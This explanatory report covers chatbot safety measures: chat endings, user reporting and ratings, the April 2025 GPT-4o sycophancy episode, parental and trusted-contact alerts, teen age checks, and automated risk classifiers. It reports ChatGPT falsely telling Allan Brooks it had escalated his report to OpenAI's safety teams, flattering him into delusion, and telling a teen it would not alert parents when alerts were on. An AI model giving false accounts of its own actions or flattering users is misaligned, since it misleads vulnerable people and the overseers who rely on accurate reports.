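Suppose a woman whose former partner attacked her tells ChatGPT, night after night, that she wants to kill him. She is fixated on harming someone, but she is also a victim who needs help. If the system ends the chat, she may conclude that even a machine will not listen to her. Users in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* described feeling "pushed away" when an update changed their AI companion. Losing a companion is different from having one chat end, but an abrupt ending could hurt someone in a similar way.

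OpenAI usually has ChatGPT keep talking to a user in crisis. The company reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that training the model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. But continuing the chat does not guarantee that the user is directed to help, since in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, the chatbot failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the mental health cases that called for it.

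The case for closing a chat is therefore strongest when the chatbot is making matters worse, for example by helping the user develop a revenge fantasy. The system could then replace the next reply with a fixed message that includes a crisis line, and the user could start a new chat without the old text. Pausing the account is riskier, because the woman may move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, where OpenAI can no longer notice if her plans become specific. If OpenAI pauses such accounts, it should at least let the user reach a crisis line and ask a person to review the decision.

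## Reporting and rating harmful replies

Ending a chat protects only the person in it. The model will keep writing similar replies to other people until the operator changes something, and the operator may not know about the problem. Most services therefore let users report harmful replies or rate any reply with a thumbs up or down. Operators may also train their models on these ratings, and doing so helped make ChatGPT worse in April 2025.

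### Three ways to send a report

To report a harmful reply on ChatGPT, a user taps thumbs down under the message, taps "Select an issue", chooses "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts, according to OpenAI's help page. Thumbs down is also the button for rating any bad reply, so a user who stops after the first tap has not told OpenAI that the reply was dangerous. GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users customise and share, have a separate menu for reporting either the conversation or the whole GPT.

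To report a message on Replika, the user taps it, chooses "Report a problem", and can add a short comment before sending the report. Replika suggests comments such as "hostile message" and "Replika ignores me", so threats and glitches go to the same team. Holding down a message opens a menu of ratings, including "Offensive" and "Meaningless", which Replika describes as a way to teach the companion. A user whose companion has harassed them has to guess which route is more likely to reach a person.

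The French company Mistral AI asks for much more. Its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* describes a seven-step form for its chatbot, Le Chat. The user picks a category, pastes in a link to the conversation, describes it, explains why it breaks the law or the rules, gives a name and email address, selects a country, and confirms that the report is true. Only reports of child sexual abuse material can be anonymous. A reviewer can do more with this form than with a single tap, but a frightened user may give up halfway or be unwilling to attach their name to an embarrassing conversation.

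| Service | Steps | How the user describes the problem | Reply from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | Chooses an issue from a list and follows prompts | None promised |
| Replika | 3, or 4 with a comment | Writes a short comment | None promised |
| Le Chat | 7 | Chooses a category and writes two explanations | May say what action it took |

On platforms where users create the characters, they can report a character as well as a single reply. JanitorAI's *How To Report Content* directs users to a report button on the character's page, next to the block button, and says that moderators review every report. CHAI's *Safety Center* says that a character's creator will not find out who reported it.

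### What the user gives up

A hostile reply may make sense only in context, so operators usually want more than the offending sentence. If a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. It may then use the feedback for research and to train its models. But a long personal conversation can still identify someone, for example by mentioning their job, town and sister's name.

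Anthropic does not normally train its models on chats from its business products, but it may do so when a user gives feedback. An employer who worries about this can turn off the rating buttons for its staff, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. ConductAtlas' *Feedback License Grant*, an entry on a website that tracks terms of service, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic use feedback "however we choose".

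Mistral AI's form gives the company a worldwide right to use the reported conversation to improve its services for as long as intellectual property rights last, which can be decades for copyright.

These terms are hardest on the people with the most serious complaints. Someone who told a chatbot about a sexual assault and received a cruel reply has to hand over their account of the assault to complain. The operator needs to read the text to investigate, but it does not need to train on it. It could ask for the two permissions separately and let the user choose which messages to send.

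### Who reads the reports

An operator's options for responding to a report depend on what caused the harmful reply. If another user designed an abusive character, the operator can remove the character and ban its creator. If the operator's own model is at fault, the operator has to fix the model or its filters. For example, OpenAI's Model Quality team may review reported content and add filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on an unreliable source.

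The best figures on reports come from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which required four AI companion companies to answer questions about July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists how many reports worldwide each company confirmed as breaches of its terms, and how many staff it had working on safety.

| Company | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm | Safety staff |
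|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chub AI | not in its terms | 47 | not in its terms | 0 |

Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they removed such images and banned the account responsible when users reported them. Nomi had seven employees, none of whom worked only on safety.

The table does not show which apps are safest, because Character.AI is much larger than the others and the figures are not per user or per chat. The figures also depend on each company's rules, because a report counts only if it describes a breach. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so the company could not confirm any reports of it. All 47 of Chub AI's reports came from "trusted flaggers", specialists in spotting illegal content.

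Character.AI's 37 safety staff included 16 moderators. If the moderators had shared the 5,333 confirmed reports equally, each would have handled between three and four a day. This figure understates their workload because it excludes the reports they rejected and all their other work. eSafety thought the team was small for the number of users.

Removing a character does not stop someone from making another one like it. In 2023, journalists found "hatebots" on Character.AI, many based on Adolf Hitler or Saddam Hussein. The company took down the ones named in the article, but Common Sense Media, an American charity that reviews media for families, later reported that similar characters were still easy to find. Its finding came from a reviewer's search, not a controlled test. A better test would be to report a set of rule-breaking characters and record how many disappear, how quickly, and whether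 copies return.

### What users hear back

A University of Chicago team led by Lan Gao studied the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how the tools moderate content. Most of the companies state what they prohibit, but few explain exactly how to report a problem or appeal a decision. Users complained of generic explanations and very slow appeals.

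Some people complain to the chatbot instead. In eSafety's 2026 survey of Australian children, 47% of those who had used a chatbot said one had made them feel upset, unsafe or otherwise bad. Of these, 45% had told the chatbot how they felt at least some of the time. Telling the chatbot does not report the problem to the company, although the chatbot may say it does.

This happened to Allan Brooks, a Toronto man with no history of mental illness. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in an AI incident register, he spent 300 hours talking to it over 21 days, more than 14 hours a day. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's Gemini eventually helped him break free of the delusion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then read the full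 conversation.

When Brooks realised that the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT that he needed to report what had happened. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and repeatedly assured him that it had alerted the safety teams. It had not, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file reports. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. According to Futurism, he told them that ChatGPT had severely affected him psychologically, and the replies included advice on how to change the name it called him.

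Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term users of companion apps, a few of whom had tried to complain. One, whose Nomi.AI companion had developed a fetish, said that when users raised problems on the company's forum, the lead developer suggested they had prompted the behaviour themselves, deleted negative posts and blocked people. A technical fault also prevented this person from posting a complaint. Another left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised real problems. A third received a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions.

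One ChatGPT user filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI over a safety measure. After the user wrote about a difficult feeling, the replies changed in tone and carried a blue badge, and the user felt punished for having the feeling. More than a month after filing the complaint, the user had heard nothing.

These accounts are too few to show how often complaints fail. Eom and colleagues recruited only from Reddit communities for companion users and did not check the accounts with the companies. They also sampled people who stayed, so they probably missed some who suffered severe harm and left. But the accounts cover several companies, and Brooks's case is similar. The suggestion that the user must have caused the problem is especially damaging, because only the user can say whether they wanted the reply, and a person who expects not to be believed may not report the next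 one.

### Why fewer reports can mean more harm

Operators can use a sudden rise in reports to spot a bad update. This works only if users are about as likely to report the kind of harm the update causes as they were to report the old kind.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats per million | 100 | 200 |
| Share that users report | 4% | 1% |
| Reports per million chats | 4 | 2 |

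Version B harms twice as many people as version A but produces half as many reports, so an operator that compares them by counting reports will choose B. More data will not correct the mistake. Over 100 million chats, the totals would be about 400 reports for A and 200 for B, and the operator would only become more confident in the wrong answer. To calculate the number of harmful chats, the operator would have to divide the number of reports by the share of harmful chats that users report, which it does not know.

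Version A might be a chatbot that insults people, and Version B one that flatters them or encourages their delusions. Users dislike an insult immediately, but they enjoy flattery and believe their delusions, so they have less reason to complain about Version B. Brooks had no complaint until he stopped believing in his discovery, and he had already been harmed by then.

Data from Claude support this explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at whether chats could weaken a person's grip on reality or their ability to judge and act for themselves, which it calls disempowerment. Among rated chats, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those with signs that the user had come to hold distorted beliefs. But the rate was well below average where users had acted against their own values or let the chatbot's judgement replace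 their own.

One likely reason for the difference is that people who acted on bad advice can see the results and regret them, while people with a false belief still think it is true. The comparison covers only chats that users chose to rate, so it doesn't measure how satisfied other users were.

Most chatbot users probably leave few ratings. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical GPTs in OpenAI's store, found that 90.81% had no user ratings. This figure is only a rough guide to how often people rate replies, because the ratings apply to a whole GPT instead of a single reply, and 85.58% of these GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations. Still, a medical chatbot can give dangerous advice to dozens of people without receiving a rating.

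Public complaints are another source of information, but they have biases too. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots by type of risk. The most common complaints were about wrong or unreliable answers. Other complaints tended to be about safety and fairness for OpenAI's models, privacy for Gemini, and security for Claude. These differences may reflect who uses each product as much as how it behaves, and users who are happy with a flattering chatbot will not complain about it on Reddit either.

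### How a rating changes the model

Companies use ratings to shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the process. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several replies, and scores each one using reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Users haven't yet rated the new replies, so companies typically train a second model on past ratings to predict what users would think.

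The result depends on how much weight each signal carries. If a user asks whether a weak business plan is any good, the model might write one frank reply and one flattering reply. The frank reply might score 0.8 on the main signal, which measures quality, and 0.5 on predicted thumbs up, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training starts to favour the flattering reply once the thumbs count for more than a third of the total, even though the operator has not asked for flattery and users' opinions have not changed.

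The companion companies Chai, Character.AI and Nomi told eSafety that they used people's past conversations to fine-tune their models. Replika has described asking users partway through a session whether the conversation makes them feel happy, neutral or sad, and using the combined answers to improve the experience. That question has the same weakness as a thumbs up, since a conversation can make someone happy now and harm them later.

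### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These emails were the first warnings to OpenAI, but a system that counted complaints would have missed them because they praised the chatbot. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

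The company was meanwhile preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial when tested separately. The engineers made many versions of the update and tried the best few on a small share of users. Users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

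Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried about the change in tone and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. The team may have discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result.

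OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's other tests looked good, and managers sided with the enthusiastic users over a few experts who were uneasy.

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

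OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second explanation, on 2 May, OpenAI said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI did not say in either explanation how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carried or how the model behaved without them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

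Complaints worked within three days in this case, but only because the flattery had become ridiculous. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. It remained the default for hundreds of millions of people, without a comparable outcry, until OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5 in August.

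OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block a launch over behaviour problems even when users like the new version, and to give its experts' impressions more weight. It also promised to put more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction. That emphasis should help with people who come to regret a conversation, as Brooks did, but not with those who still believe what the chatbot told them.

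### Better ways to complain

The simplest improvement would be a receipt for each report. The app could show the user a reference number and save a copy of the reported text. The app itself would have to issue the receipt, because a model can make up a reference number, just as ChatGPT falsely claimed to have sent a report to the safety teams. If a user tells the chatbot they want to report it, the app could display the real reporting form.

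Companies also need to answer reports within a reasonable time. eSafety argues that they should employ enough people to do this. After receiving questions from eSafety, Chai told the regulator about upgrades to its reporting system. A fixed deadline would make delays easier to spot, but it could encourage companies to send quick, empty replies like the ones Brooks received. Companies should therefore state in each reply whether a person read the report and what they did about it. If that involved another user's account, the company may have to leave out some details for privacy.

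Users should be able to appeal when a company rejects their report or when a safety measure affects them by mistake. Eom and colleagues suggest letting users appeal disruptive safety interventions, which would have helped the user who felt punished by the blue badge. Gao's team recommends clearer reasons for each decision, and warnings instead of blocks where possible. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, particularly at a company as small as Nomi, where the person who receives the complaint may have built the product.

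Users need somewhere else to take complaints that the company ignores. Chai tells Australian users on its safety page that they can take unresolved complaints to the regulator eSafety. Some laws now require operators to provide a way to report problems. A regulator can demand figures that companies would not otherwise publish and notice when several companies receive the same complaint.

Public registers of AI incidents are open to a wider audience but are less useful to an individual. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,705 entries from three registers, including the OECD's, using one news article for each. Its classification of responses to these incidents needed a new category for avoidance and denial. The registers draw on publicly reported incidents, so they mostly contain cases that journalists covered. Brooks has an entry because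 newspapers wrote about him. A user with a similar experience but no publicity would still depend on the company's own form.

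## Alerts to parents and chosen contacts

In a safety notification, the operator tells someone who knows the user that the user may be in danger. ChatGPT can alert a teenager's parent, or a friend or relative whom an adult user has chosen. The family decides whether to turn the alerts on, but OpenAI's software and staff decide when to send one.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026 for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user names one adult in the settings and gives that person's email address and preferably a phone number. OpenAI sends the person an invitation with the user's name and an explanation of the role. The person has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, OpenAI tells the user, who can pick someone else.

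After that, nothing happens unless OpenAI's monitoring software flags a conversation in which the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. ChatGPT then tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the conversation, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under an hour for this review.

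If the reviewers agree the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It names the user and says they discussed suicide in a worrying way, but includes nothing the user wrote. It asks the contact to check in, warns that the system may have misread the conversation, and says the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe.

The early warning lets the user speak to the contact before OpenAI does, or prepare them for a false alarm. The one-hour target covers only the review, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI tells users not to treat the feature as an emergency service.

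### Finding the setting

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, wanted to know whether these people would come across the Trusted Contact feature. Chatterjee already used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about it, and neither had the story's editor or several other users they asked.

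Megan Lim, an NPR producer who had never used ChatGPT, then created an account on her phone. The set-up screens did not mention the feature. When Lim asked about it in a voice chat, ChatGPT said it could not see such a feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. After being corrected, it agreed that the feature existed and said it could not notify anyone unless the user had set the feature up beforehand.

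OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice chats, which may explain the first answer. In text chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone seems suicidal. That is late to start, because the invited person has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

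Two psychologists gave NPR further reasons to ask users for a contact early. Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups run by her organisation, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman said people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may ignore a chatbot's suggestion to involve a friend. Someone creating an account doesn't face that obstacle and could name a contact as they would on a form at the doctor's, and OpenAI would only need to add one screen to the set-up.

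### Parental controls

Teenagers cannot use Trusted Contact. Alerts about them go to a parent or guardian through the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Either the adult or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one adult.

The parent can turn off features such as voice, image generation or memory, and the teenager cannot turn them back on. Once the accounts are linked, the alerts and a filter for sensitive content are on by default, as is permission for OpenAI to use the teenager's chats to improve its models. Quiet hours, which limit when the teenager can chat, are off by default. So are study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints before answers.

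OpenAI has gradually added reasons for alerting a parent.

| What the alert is about | Introduced | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A serious self-harm concern | September 2025 | Trained reviewers |
| A permanent ban over violence | July 2026 | May be a different review process |
| Possible disordered eating | September 2026 | Trained reviewers |
| A chat ended or an account paused over violence | Late 2026, gradually | May be a different review process |

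The alert gives the general type of concern and may include advice on where to get help. OpenAI's support staff will not give parents the transcript. In its announcement of the controls, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms but argued that it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

### Who gets the teen version

ChatGPT for Teens is the ordinary chatbot with extra filters, reminders and study tools. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers get this version whether or not a parent is involved, but OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked.

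A user who gives an age between 13 and 17 is automatically given the teen version. To find teenagers who claim to be older, OpenAI uses age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026. A model estimates the user's age from clues such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they chat and how long they have had the account. Android Authority reported that if the system can't determine the user's age, it treats them as under 18. An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

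Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, tried to trigger age prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, writing about puberty, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but the accounts never moved to the teen version.

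According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI says that an age prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals. Until then, the user gets some extra protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. The test showed that a 13-year-old could spend a week in the adult version after stating their age, though it was too short to show that age prediction fails. Caution makes sense when the clues are ambiguous, since an adult might well ask about a child's homework. But when a user repeatedly writes that they are 13, OpenAI could apply the teen protections immediately and let any adults verify their age afterwards. That would fit its stated policy of putting teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when the three conflict.

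The assessment also found gaps in the time controls. Testers could get around quiet hours and study hours without a parent's help. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made study hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers had split into several chats.

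Most teenagers would rarely see a reminder. They use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). When a reminder did appear, nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). OpenAI presented this as a sign that reminders work, but some of those chats would have ended by then anyway, and the figure includes no comparison with similar chats that had no reminder.

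### Testing the alerts

The Institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the teen version on 18 August 2026, so it could repeat the same prompts afterwards. It ran about half of its 4,000-odd prompts between 13 July and 17 August, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September.

For the main test of the alerts, the testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, one who was suicidal, one who self-harmed and two who had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The teenager explicitly disclosed the problem in every conversation, but no parent's account received an alert.

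The testers received four alerts during their broader mental health testing, which used two accounts over several weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline or a doctor.

| Accounts | Prompts | Prompts calling for a crisis resource | Alerts | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | Up to an hour of chat each | Explicit disclosures in every chat | 0 | – |
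| One account before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| One account after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing the topic |

Three of the alerts were about suicide and self-harm, and one was about disordered eating. None of the post-launch alerts gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not repeat them when the testers continued on the same subjects. A parent who reads such an alert on Friday can't tell whether their child wrote something alarming that morning or two days earlier. Including the time would make the alerts more useful without revealing anything the teenager wrote.

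The Institute concluded that the alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has spent months using ChatGPT for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without setting off an alert.

OpenAI's simpler explanation was that many of the new accounts had not finished linking, which it told the Institute takes about three hours. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a representative said OpenAI uses the time to check identities, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. The company has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once accounts are linked. The Institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by its conclusion.

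OpenAI's explanation is hard to judge because the Institute doesn't say how many accounts had been linked for longer. The explanation could account for most of the result if there were two, but it is poor if there were ten. Either way, OpenAI had not told parents clearly about the delay, and it changed its help page only after the assessment. Parents who link accounts because of an immediate worry need to know that the alerts may not work until the next day.

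The evidence that alerts depend on an account's history is weaker than the evidence that they are unreliable. The older accounts sent more crisis prompts than anyone could fit into an hour, so they had more chances to trigger an alert. The accounts that received alerts were also on paid plans, while the new ones were free, although OpenAI has not indicated that this matters. A clearer test would use a few dozen accounts on the same plan, all linked for at least a day. Half would have a history of weeks of sensitive conversations and half would have only homework conversations, and all would then send the same disclosure.

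Comparing the four alerts with the 792 crisis prompts also makes the alerts look worse than they should. The prompts covered many conditions, including psychosis and mania, for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, and most parents wouldn't want a separate message about every worrying sentence. The lack of any alerts for the new accounts is more troubling, because most of those conversations were about the dangers that the alerts are supposed to cover.

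When the Institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, the same kinds of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their operators expect conversations about distress, so OpenAI could not easily copy them.

### Fewer crisis lines, more trusted adults

An alert is a backup only if ChatGPT itself directs the teenager to help. Before and after the launch, the Institute used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to send ChatGPT 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource.

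| What the reply included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The changes varied by subject. ChatGPT named a crisis line in 88% of replies about suicide and self-harm before the launch and 77% after it. For depression, the share fell from 63% to 3%, but for drugs and alcohol it rose from 4% to 58%. Replies also became shorter, and far fewer included a question such as whether the user was safe at that moment. The reviewers still judged much of the advice clinically sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie figure and treated fainting as a sign of physical danger.

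The teen version may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between July and September. The Institute also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis lines displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true if more teenagers were discussing a crisis, or if ChatGPT displayed more helplines for subjects outside the Institute's prompts. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a helpline appeared.

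The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it. OpenAI called the findings inaccurate. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media, which runs the Institute, receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. Common Sense Media lists the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, among the Institute's funders. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had also backed the same child safety measure in California in January. These ties could bias the Institute in either direction, but they do not explain the missing alerts. The Institute says that it alone controls its research and what it publishes, though it let OpenAI check a draft for errors.

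### How many families the alerts can reach

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. There seems to be no public figure for linked teenagers' accounts either. Torney and Radesky, who are both connected with the Institute, listed that figure among their open questions in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* in August 2026. They also argued, mainly from the record of social media, that most families get little benefit from such controls because they find them confusing or never start using them.

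The number of families who link their accounts can matter more than the quality of the detection. OpenAI has the real figures, but an invented example shows why. Suppose 1,000 teenagers in crisis use ChatGPT, 800 of them are in the teen version, and 200 of those have linked a parent. If the system detects the crisis in half of the linked teenagers, 100 parents receive an alert. Improving detection to 90% would raise the number to 180. Persuading another 400 of these families to link their accounts would raise it to 300 at the original detection rate.

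The Institute suggests requiring teenagers to link a parent before they can use ChatGPT, or creating another way for those who haven't to get help. A requirement would lead more teenagers to link a parent, but those whose parents refuse, or who can't ask their parents, would lose access or claim to be adults. Because age prediction is slow, some of those who claim to be adults would then have fewer protections than they have now.

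### When an alert could make things worse

The argument for alerts is that contact with other people protects against suicide, which is OpenAI's stated reason for Trusted Contact. Even Lockman, who doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to reach out, described connection as a strong protective factor. But whether an alert provides this protection depends on who receives it.

Amara, one of the Institute's invented teenagers, is 14 and lives with an abusive father; her mother is dead. The Institute counted the missing alerts on her accounts as failures, as it did for the other teenagers. But if a real girl in that position had linked her account to her father's, an alert might have put her in more danger. Sending no alert would not have protected her either, because she needed an adult outside the home and a crisis line.

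OpenAI's reviewers could often spot an unsafe home, because the teenager may have described it in the conversation they are reading. The company's help page for parents does not mention a different procedure for such cases. An adult user can choose a friend instead of a relative as a contact, but a teenager can link only to a parent or guardian. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, would give the reviewers someone else to alert. An adult who was grooming the teenager might volunteer, so OpenAI would need to check the person carefully.

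Alerts could also discourage teenagers from writing about a crisis. A 15-year-old who knows that a message about self-harm may reach their mother might keep it to themselves, move to another chatbot or unlink the accounts to stop the alerts. But a teenager who can't bring themselves to tell a parent may be relieved when someone else does. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common. OpenAI could start by checking whether teenagers write about self-harm less often after linking their accounts.

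Hiding the alerts from teenagers would avoid the problem only until the first alert arrived. In one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old with a linked account that it would not contact their parents, even though the alerts were on. Someone who confides in a chatbot because of that promise, and whose parents are then alerted, has good reason not to confide in it again. OpenAI warns adults before it notifies a trusted contact, but its help page describes no such warning for teenagers. A warning would let teenagers speak to their parents first, as adults can with their contact, or ask for a different person to be alerted if home is not safe. Some would panic or take back what they had written, so the reviewers would still need to read the original conversation.

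## Automatic detection of risk in conversations

Before OpenAI can alert a parent or trusted contact, its software has to find the risky conversation among hundreds of millions of others. Operators do this in stages, because a model that can judge difficult conversations well is too slow and expensive to run on every conversation.

### From a message to an alarm

The first stage is usually a small classifier. To build one, a company writes a safety policy and has people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under it. The classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common, without receiving the policy itself, then scores each new message for categories such as self-harm or violence. It is fast and costs little to run, but the company has to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

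In the second stage, a larger model evaluates the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's internal model, Safety Reasoner, which receives the written policy with the text and reasons about how the policy applies. For self-harm, Safety Reasoner reviews only the text selected by small classifiers, which are tuned to miss as little as possible. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

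The judge makes mistakes too. OpenAI reported F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% for Safety Reasoner on two public test sets. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that a detector catches. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the published versions of its judge. The judge's main advantage is that changing its policy takes OpenAI less time than retraining a classifier.

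An operator can score a single message, a reply, an image, a whole chat or an account's history for risk. If the score is high, the system may change the reply, display a crisis line or queue the conversation for human review. OpenAI has also moved sensitive conversations to safer models. Sometimes the system acts against the account. In a lawsuit covered in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. She says he harmed her in a different way, by using ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her.

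Some of these checks run while the conversation continues, so the user doesn't have to wait. But the user may read a harmful reply before the system reacts, as happened with Bing.

### Setting the threshold

The operator has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. One way to choose it is to run the classifier on chats that people have already labelled and count the mistakes at each threshold. The figures below are for a hypothetical test on 10,000 chats, 100 of which involve a real crisis.

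| Threshold | Crises caught | Harmless chats marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
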